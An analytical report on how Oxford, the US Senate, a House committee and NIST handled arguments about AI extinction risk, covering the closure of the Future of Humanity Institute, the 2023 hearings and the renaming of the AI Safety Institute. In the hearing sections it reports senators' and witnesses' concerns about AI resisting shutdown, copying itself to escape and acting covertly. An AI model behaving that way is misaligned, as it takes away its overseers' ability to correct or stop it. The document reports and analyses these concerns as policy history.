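The faculty also had grievances. It reproved the institute's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The university is responsible for its staff's data and their safety abroad, so both rules had a purpose. The institute also once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges.

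These were small irritations, but the friction also stopped the institute from expanding a project. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting effort at the institute, and he wanted to add medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid outside software engineers. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he came to worry about the other risks the institute studied. Nobody can know whether any government would have acted on the forecasts.

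Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it loses an enormous amount of value, which gave him an unusual reason to resent delay. Someone who accepts this argument would consider slow paperwork a serious wrong, but an administrator who hasn't read the paper or disagrees with it would see a colleague refusing to complete a form.

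The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020, and a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In 2021 the institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The request invited the vice-chancellor to overrule a faculty at a funder's suggestion, which was unlikely to improve relations with the faculty, though staff may have thought it natural for the donor to speak up when its grant was sitting unused.

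### Why did the university close it?

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and other measures to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair, who declined to comment, arrived in 2018. Staff also suspected the faculty of sabotaging a plan to move the institute to the Faculty of Physics. Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. Their accounts are good evidence of what the faculty did, but much weaker evidence of its motives. Sandberg, who called the process a "gradual suffocation", put it down to rigid rules and slow decisions that did not suit a fast-moving institute, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have wished the institute harm.

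Other insiders blamed the institute's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there who went on to run a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

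Their testimony deserves more weight than the staff's suspicions, because both men had worked hard for the institute and had no obvious reason to take the university's side. But it doesn't rule out some hostility from the faculty. Administrators who have spent years chasing missing forms may become less willing to do favours, and researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking permission.

The institute also had reputational trouble. In autumn 2022 the business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent backer of effective altruism, collapsed in a fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email himself with an apology, and the university suspended and investigated him.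 In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

None of this can explain a freeze that began in 2020. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a 2024 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had been consulted for a university review of the institute before the email came out, described relations at that point as "already highly dysfunctional". But in late 2023, after both scandals, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute may have lost allies who could have rescued it because of the scandals. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision and the university told him it had not. He says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

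The student newspaper *Cherwell* reported the closure under the headline "Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University", and the *Guardian* called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in a headline. These headlines came too late to influence the decision, but they suggest the kind of attention a university might want to avoid.

The university gave an even shorter explanation in public. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The statement also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, he received the same statement.

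### Had the administrators understood the argument?

The disputes recorded in accounts of the closure are about appointments, grants, procedures and who had authority over them. No account describes an administrator who considered the case for AI risk and found it confusing or wrong. Even if a clearer explanation of the risk had convinced administrators that AI might kill everyone, they would still have had to check the contracts of Kulveit's software engineers.

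The institute had also shown that it could adapt to an audience. Sandberg recalled that its members began to publish at AI conferences when AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Parliament invited at least eight of the institute's staff to present their work, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. The institute did not make a comparable effort with the faculty that employed it. Ough found that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on that relationship.

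Sandberg drew much the same lesson. He wrote that the institute should have invested more in university politics and social ties, made sure that both sides could see what they gained from the arrangement, and gradually replaced its informal structure as it grew. He also admitted that the institute had several times badly misjudged how others at Oxford would receive its messages, and he recommended finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders". He gave no examples, so the messages may have had nothing to do with extinction.

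Evidence standards also played a part. An academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers did not seem to have much regard for the institute, which may reflect the shift away from journal papers. One commenter in the *FHI has shut down yesterday* thread sympathised with Oxford because the line between inquiry and "activistic" research had blurred, and cited a proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was low quality and perhaps even harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks instead of studying the institutions that produce them all. Her criticism was informed, but there is no sign that it guided the faculty.

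The same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 and worked on some of the same questions. Ough called it "less zany" and more academically legible. The institute's *History of GPI* lists staff papers in leading philosophy journals, including one in *The Philosophical Quarterly* on AI takeover and one in *Philosophical Studies* on designing AI systems that allow people to shut them down. David Thorstad, the critic of power-seeking arguments, was also on its staff. Philosophers in the faculty could evidently argue either side of catastrophic AI risk if they published in the usual way.

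But the Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, and its history gives no reason. If the faculty or the university forced the closure, conventional publishing offered less protection than the comparison suggests. The comparison still holds if the institute ran out of money or its leaders chose to stop. Oxford was still interested in the future of AI. Within four months of closing Bostrom's institute, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking". The lab's stated theme was human flourishing, so its creation is weak evidence of how the faculty regarded extinction.

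The available evidence suggests that the institute closed mainly because working relations broke down, and that a disagreement about what counts as good academic work made this worse. The university reviewed the institute before the email scandal, and that review could change this judgement. If the reviewers mostly complained about missing paperwork and poor management, the former administrators were right. Complaints that the research was speculative would mean that the argument about AI risk mattered more than anyone at the institute has reported.

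## The US Senate in 2023: extinction heard as job loss

Unlike Oxford's administrators, who could run a faculty without judging the argument about extinction, senators who want to write rules for AI have to decide how seriously to take it. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and its chair presented one of Altman's warnings about the end of humanity to him as a remark about jobs. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

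### "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs"

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms people had already suffered, such as housing discrimination and impersonation fraud, and said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

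In his questions, he quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

Altman was writing about human extinction, not jobs. The sentence comes from his old blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". He then compared the threat with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe".

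Blumenthal had asked two questions, and Altman answered the one about jobs. He expected AI to affect employment significantly, in ways that were hard to predict, and he expected better jobs to follow. He also urged the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and one that people largely control. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but the sentence Blumenthal had read out was about superhuman machines. Altman had moved the conversation from extinction and future machines to jobs and a current product.

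Montgomery then described IBM's training courses. Marcus said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would eventually replace a large fraction of jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and that the senators should find out.

Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman repeated that jobs mattered, then said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which "could happen a lot of different ways". He did not describe any of them. He said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator asked about opinion polls and elections. A little later, Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that their descriptions of the challenges were hard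 to forget, and gave "things can go quite wrong" as his example.

### Did Blumenthal misunderstand?

The simplest explanation is that Blumenthal replaced an unfamiliar claim with the nearest familiar one. For generations, politicians have worried about machines taking jobs, and a phrase like "the continued existence of humanity" can easily sound like exaggeration. Blumenthal had just praised Altman for drawing attention to AI's pitfalls, so distrust doesn't explain the exchange. He also didn't ask for better evidence.

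Blumenthal may instead have understood Altman's sentence and steered the conversation towards something his voters could picture. He had raised job loss in his opening statement, before he mentioned the sentence. Near the end of the hearing, Altman asked the senators to spend time on the risks of more capable systems too, and Blumenthal replied, "Having talked to you privately, I agree". He added that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

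Blumenthal's words in May best fit a misreading, not a deliberate attempt to steer the hearing toward jobs. He may have half-believed that Altman could not have meant the sentence literally. If he had wanted to talk about jobs, he could have asked about them without suggesting that Altman had meant jobs all along. His account of his voters doesn't much support the steering theory either. At a second hearing in July, he said that what "rivets their attention" was the science-fiction image of a machine out of control, though two more months of headlines may explain that. The private conversations make a misreading less certain, and whoever drafted the question could probably settle it.

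Altman's part is easier to judge, since he knew what he had written and did not correct the chair's interpretation. He may not have wanted to contradict a senator in public, or to discuss human extinction as the head of a company with a product to sell. Marcus could tell the senators that the interpretation was wrong, but only Altman could tell them what he had meant, and he did not make that clear by saying "significant harm to the world".

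Altman was far more specific when a senator asked him for rules. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and asked for two or three reforms in plain English. When Montgomery proposed transparency, he asked what she meant by it. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked him to send the details. Altman's answer did not quite match the question, since Kennedy had described people misusing AI and the escape test concerns loss of control, but it gave Kennedy something he could put in a bill.

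Marcus said near the end of the hearing that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". A few minutes later Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out the risks he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything and went on to his next question without waiting for an answer.

### A statement in 22 words

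Altman soon signed a much blunter one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

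A short preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might make it easier. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The organisers also wanted to make the signatories' concern common knowledge, so that an expert who worried privately could see how many others did too.

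This sentence is plainly about extinction rather than jobs, and in that respect it was clearer than anything Altman had told the Senate. But it leaves out how AI would cause extinction, including whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from systems nobody can control. Its only evidence is the list of signatures, and it proposes no action, so a senator who fully agreed with it would still not know what to vote for. These omissions probably helped to attract signatures, since people who disagree about mechanisms and remedies can all accept the sentence.

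The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows how much attention the signatories wanted for extinction risk from AI. They did not give a probability or claim that the three dangers were equally likely or equally well understood. Governments already have agencies and treaties for pandemics and nuclear war, and they have past cases to study, because pandemics have killed millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attack. Extinction by AI has no precedent. The press release was less careful than the statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and it described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, although the signatures could show only that the signatories thought so.

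### Bengio and Russell explain loss of control

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, and the transcript also appears as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Bengio testified with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another signatory. The third witness, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, spoke mainly about biological weapons.

Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He warned that malicious people could use AI to cause severe harm, or that a system could cause it by accident if it "develops strategies that are misaligned with our values and norms". He gave governments four things to act on: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match people's intentions, how capable they are,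 and how much they can affect in the world. He later estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely. He said this came from his calculations but did not explain them, and no senator asked him to. He also quoted Altman's line from May, but with "terribly wrong" in place of "quite wrong".

Russell asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He traced the danger to systems with badly specified objectives, which he called the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His real-world example was social media, where developers trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learned to manipulate users to get them. He said that nobody even knows what objectives language models have.

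The witnesses used several other comparisons, and Blumenthal took up some of them.

| Comparison | Witness | What it illustrated | Taken up by a senator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens email to say they are coming, and humanity is "out of the office" | Russell | People ignored Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control | Yes, by Blumenthal |
| The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismisses atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 | Russell, in writing | Experts can badly underestimate a technology | Yes, by Blumenthal |
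| Nuclear bombs as open-source software | Bengio, quoting Hinton | Releasing a powerful model lets anyone misuse it | Yes, by Blumenthal |
| King Midas | Russell | A system can do harm by pursuing the wrong objective | No |
| Limits on how often a reactor may have a major accident | Russell | Safety rules can set a number and tighten it | No |
| Enriched uranium sold in supermarkets | Russell | A supplier should share liability for misuse | No |

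Blumenthal repeated the images that convey urgency or danger. He said people had to be "back in the office to answer that email", which he called a blaring siren, and then asked about threats to the 2024 election, because nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Nobody repeated the Midas story, the only image that explained why a system might do harm without anyone intending it. Senator Marsha Blackburn came closest when she said social media's makers had never intended to harm children. But she was thinking of how people had used the technology, and no witness connected her point to Russell's algorithms.

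Even so, Blumenthal had a much better grasp of the claim than his question in May suggested. He described superhuman AI that could "on its own" create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. In his opening statement he spoke of a system "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". The instrumental convergence argument implies that nobody would have to program this resistance in, but neither Bengio nor Russell explained that in their spoken testimony. Blumenthal also told the hearing that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". He now treated the two as separate, but still called job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

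He was most precise about remedies. He asked whether the law should require a way to shut systems down, pressed for a duty to report incidents, and warned that product recalls fail unless somebody enforces them.

Hawley was more worried about who would own AI than about humans losing control of it. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one to three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Nothing he said suggests that he misunderstood Bengio or Russell, and a clearer account of loss of control would probably not have changed his priorities.

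### Thirty seconds for a probability of doom

By July, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill based partly on testimony from the earlier hearings. It would have denied AI companies protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Senators at the May hearing had repeatedly said they regretted failing to regulate social media, and the bill addressed a problem they already knew.

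Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough. He and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums from September to December. These were closed meetings between senators and invited experts. At the first, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats, he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand.

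The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) called for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". He asked participants to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons and to find less clumsy analogies. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reported from interviews with attendees that Schumer then gave each of the 17 participants up to 30 seconds to state their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for AGI.

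AI safety researchers usually have to explain this habit to outsiders, but the majority leader had adopted it himself. The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, gave a double-digit percentage but thought the exact number unimportant. He considered the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) all unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy institute, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

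Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that doom was "a decision problem" and that the people in the room were not forecasting the weather, because their decisions would affect the outcome. He also said that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This observation needs some caution, because Miller does not list who gave which answer and Russell directs a research centre devoted to the problem. Seventeen people answered in under nine minutes and their numbers varied widely, but we can't tell from the numbers whether the speakers disagree about the technology or have different interests to protect.

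Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that Schumer confirmed p(doom) had come up but declined to give his own number. He also said that some participants he had expected to worry about catastrophe were less alarmed than that. Apart from the four hosts, two senators attended at least part of the doomsday forum, while five came to the one on national security that afternoon.

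The discussion did reach Schumer, who told the forum in his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that progress in alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government had a role in achieving it quickly. He did not propose a budget or a bill. Mike Rounds, a Republican co-host, told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would resist proposals that someone else had already claimed. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer called comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious". No law on loss of control had passed by the end of the year.

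Some obstacles had nothing to do with how well senators understood the risk. Axios mentioned dozens of competing priorities and a partisan fight over spending. Rounds also worried that strict American rules would drive AI developers to the country's adversaries, just as he expected European regulation to drive them to the United States.

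## The House Science Committee's letter on AI safety research

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to complain about the quality of AI safety research. Eight days earlier, senators had heard estimates of p(doom) at Schumer's eighth forum. NIST is the federal agency that specialises in measurement, and President Biden had just given it an AI Safety Institute to run, which was going to fund outside researchers. The letter was signed by Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, and four subcommittee leaders, Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Valerie Foushee and Jay Obernolte.

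Unlike Blumenthal in May, the committee members who signed the letter showed no sign of misunderstanding the argument about extinction. They raised the kind of objections to the evidence that a journal editor might raise.

### The charges and their footnotes

In the central passage of the Office of Rep. Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the members wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by subject experts. They saw "significant disagreement" about the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions. They also complained of claims without evidence, missing peer review, results that others could not reproduce, secrecy, and evaluations that lacked construct validity. They expected NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same standards as other federally funded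 scientists.

Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* quoted the "self-referential" charge as being about "the [AI] community". The inserted "AI" makes the charge sound like a complaint about AI research in general, but the preceding sentence in the letter is about AI safety.

The charge about outside criticism was largely fair, given how much of the field's work had appeared only on forums and company websites. Self-citation by itself proves less, because researchers in a small new field have few other people to cite. To justify the word "often" and show that AI safety is unusual, someone would have to count how many of the field's citations go to the same circle of authors and compare that figure with the same figure for another young field.

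The members cited the Statement on AI Risk, the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman had signed, as an example of claims without evidence. The statement does lack evidence, but nobody had presented it as a research finding or asked NIST to pay for it, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the research NIST might fund. The members' own short letter also made broad claims about a whole field, and the people who signed the statement could fairly ask for the same leeway.

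The footnote on peer review supports its sentence better. It cites a 2023 report on AI and biological attacks from RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. No academic journal had reviewed the report, though RAND runs its own review process for its research reports. The report was still an odd example of a field that exaggerates, because RAND's full results, published the month after the letter, showed no significant added risk from the models of the time.

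Poor reproducibility is a real problem, but it is not unique to AI safety. Anyone who tests a company's model over the internet may be unable to repeat the test once the company changes or withdraws the model. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their prompts, settings and scoring rules. Nine months after the letter, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) still asked the institute to show developers how to make evaluations reproducible and to have developers support third-party testing.

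### Construct validity

A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, depression or danger. A test has construct validity if its scores track the construct it is supposed to measure. A reproducible test can still lack construct validity. For example, a bathroom scale may show the same number every morning without measuring how fit its owner is.

Suppose a research group wants to know which of two models would be more dangerous in the hands of someone planning a biological attack. It writes 100 multiple-choice questions on virology with four options each, so guessing would score about 25. Model A scores 85 and model B scores 60, and the group announces that A is more dangerous. To get from the scores to that conclusion, the group has to assume that:

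- Model A knows the subject and did not simply memorise the questions from its training data.
- The knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. If a search engine supplies it in a minute, the model adds little.
- Attackers fail because they lack this knowledge, and not because they lack materials or laboratory skill.
- Model A will share what it knows. If it refuses dangerous requests and B answers them, B may be the more dangerous of the two.

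The group could check its benchmark against a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Suppose the benchmark ranks model A above model B, but novices complete 20% of the steps with only a search engine, 22% with model A, and 35% with model B. The benchmark would then be a bad measure of danger, even though it may measure knowledge of virology well. If higher scores went with larger gains for novices across many models, the group would have some grounds for using the cheaper benchmark in place of the laboratory task. Even then, the laboratory task would not measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

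A company that offers a low score as proof of safety relies on similar assumptions, so the criticism doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI risk. The criticism was probably the most useful part of the letter, because researchers can act on it.

NIST later took up the problem, and by March 2026 it had drafted guidance on benchmark tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the guidance as a way to improve the "validity and reproducibility" of evaluations. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, sent NIST evidence from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. They used twelve measures of reliability drawn from safety-critical engineering. Such measures matter because an average score does not show how consistently a model succeeds.

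### Secret findings and slow science

Researchers can partly answer the charge of secrecy by pointing out that a full account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help the next person plan one. A research group can publish its method, the number of participants and the overall result, and show the dangerous details only to reviewers with security clearance. But this risk doesn't excuse a company that withholds a result because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable.

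The committee later made similar allowances for the government. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a bill on NIST's AI centre, would let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation and would bar the centre from releasing a company's information without the company's consent. The centre's publications would go through NIST's internal review where the director found that practicable, and RAND also had an internal process. The bill would not require review by an academic journal.

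In a June letter, the Office of Sen. Budd (2026) called for more openness, arguing that published findings help later researchers. An executive order had let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of frontier models with developers and researchers.

How fast the research should move is harder to settle. The members wrote that developing good evaluations "could itself take years" and that NIST should not rush. Companies release new models much faster than that, so a three-year study of a 2023 model would have described a product hardly anyone still used. AI safety researchers can reply that an early result with its limits plainly stated is better than none. That justifies publishing before a journal has finished its review, but not leaving out a comparison group. Fast teams also usually have time for outside criticism, since after a six-week experiment they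 can usually find two critics to read the work within another week.

The underlying disagreement is about the risk of waiting. If a catastrophe could happen within a few years, careful research may arrive too late. But the members wanted better evidence for such claims, so they had no reason to lower the standard because of one. Lofgren made a similar complaint about evidence in 2024, when she opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

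### The planned grant to RAND

The members also worried about who would get the money. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reports that, according to Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, NIST told committee staff on 2 November that it intended to make AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then left the plans out of a public session on 17 November and a congressional briefing on 11 December. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

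Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, named RAND. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. The two sources also said that lawmakers and their staff disliked RAND's growing focus on existential risk and its ties to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also funded Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as an effective altruist.

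The evidence that the committee objected to effective altruism comes from two anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a company with a stake in how the government tests AI. The objection to awarding grants without a competition doesn't depend on either source, and would apply whichever recipient NIST chose.

The policy professional also claimed that researchers on existential risk had "no benchmarks that they're using". The members instead complained that some evaluations failed to measure what they were supposed to measure, which implies that the researchers did have evaluations.

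### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 the distrust reportedly spread to NIST's own staff. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute, fearing that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had pioneered the training of language models on human feedback at OpenAI and later started a project to test frontier models independently.

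VentureBeat's report of threats to resign cites "at least two" anonymous sources. It did not say how many people had made such threats or whether the sources worked at NIST. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the headline in *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*. One saw nothing in the article to support it, while another thought threatening to resign was concrete enough to count as a revolt.

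Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, said on the record that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Biden's executive order required NIST to study. He also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to well-grounded measurement, might be apprehensive about having to help evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

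The Commerce Department appointed Christiano in April. Ars Technica then looked for public announcements from NIST staff who might be considering leaving and found none. The department doesn't comment on staffing, so someone may have left without announcing it. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, exaggerated his job, since Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.

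If VentureBeat's sources were right, the staff worried about Christiano's associations and about NIST's reputation for careful measurement. He was a fairly strong candidate by the criteria in the December letter, because the members had asked for better evaluations and he had worked on them.

### "Safety" leaves the name

The letter's signatories wanted to keep the institute. In February 2024 Stevens and Obernolte led a request for more money for it, which Lofgren also signed, according to the Office of Rep. Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). That September Obernolte, Lucas and Lofgren joined Ted Lieu in sponsoring U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9497* (2024), a bill to establish an AI centre at NIST. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Humane Intelligence among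 the bill's supporters. Humane Intelligence's co-founder Rumman Chowdhury had welcomed the December letter and complained of "AI governance hype".

House Science Committee Democrats' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill kept "safety" in its statement of purpose but took it out of the name, two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

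Some Republicans had by then come to associate the word "safety" with censorship. In a letter to RAND's Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, attacked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and treated the government's concern about AI harms as a pretext for controlling speech. He quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had defined AI risks as threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions. The House members had objected to vague definitions on scientific grounds, but vagueness was also a political problem. When one word covers extinction, discrimination and misinformation, an opponent of rules on misinformation has a reason to reject everything the word covers.

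Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* reported in February 2025 that Vice President JD Vance's remarks about moving away from AI safety had led observers to expect the institute's focus to change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June.

| Date | Name | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Biden administration |
| September 2024 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Sponsors of a House bill |
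| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Trump administration |
| June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Sponsors of a House bill |

Even people who follow the subject mix up the center's name. The National Fair Housing Alliance calls it the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation" in its comment letter, and the text Obernolte offered for the 2026 bill uses "Security" in the body and "Standards" in a table of contents entry.

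In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies, guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

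Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The list of tasks partly supports both views. It still includes testing whether AI can help with weapons, which is a concern about misuse, but it does not include loss of control. The closest task is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. American systems could in principle also behave covertly if their training went wrong, but a hostile government is a more familiar threat.

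"Demonstrable" also sets a standard of evidence. An official who applies it strictly will not study a danger until somebody has demonstrated it, and demonstrating it may require the research the official has declined to do.

### Obernolte's bill

Obernolte wanted the centre to outlast changes of president. At a hearing in early 2026 he said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, and MeriTalk reported that he thought the old institute and the new centre shared many functions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the centre into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards.

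Obernolte and Foushee, another signatory of the 2023 letter, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the committee approved 29–0 on 25 June. The word "safety" still appeared in the title of a press release from Foushee's office, *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026).

The bill would give the centre a programme of measurement research but no power to regulate. The version offered to the committee authorised $20 million a year, let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, and included a clause ending the centre five years after enactment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.

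According to the House Science Committee's record, members also amended a bill about measurement, by voice vote, to include research on explaining how models reach their outputs, standards for AI agents, and assessments of AI that carries out AI research autonomously. AI safety researchers had long wanted this work, and all three additions bear on whether people can keep control of advanced systems.

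In July Obernolte went further and sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

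## Biological weapons: what counts as evidence of added risk

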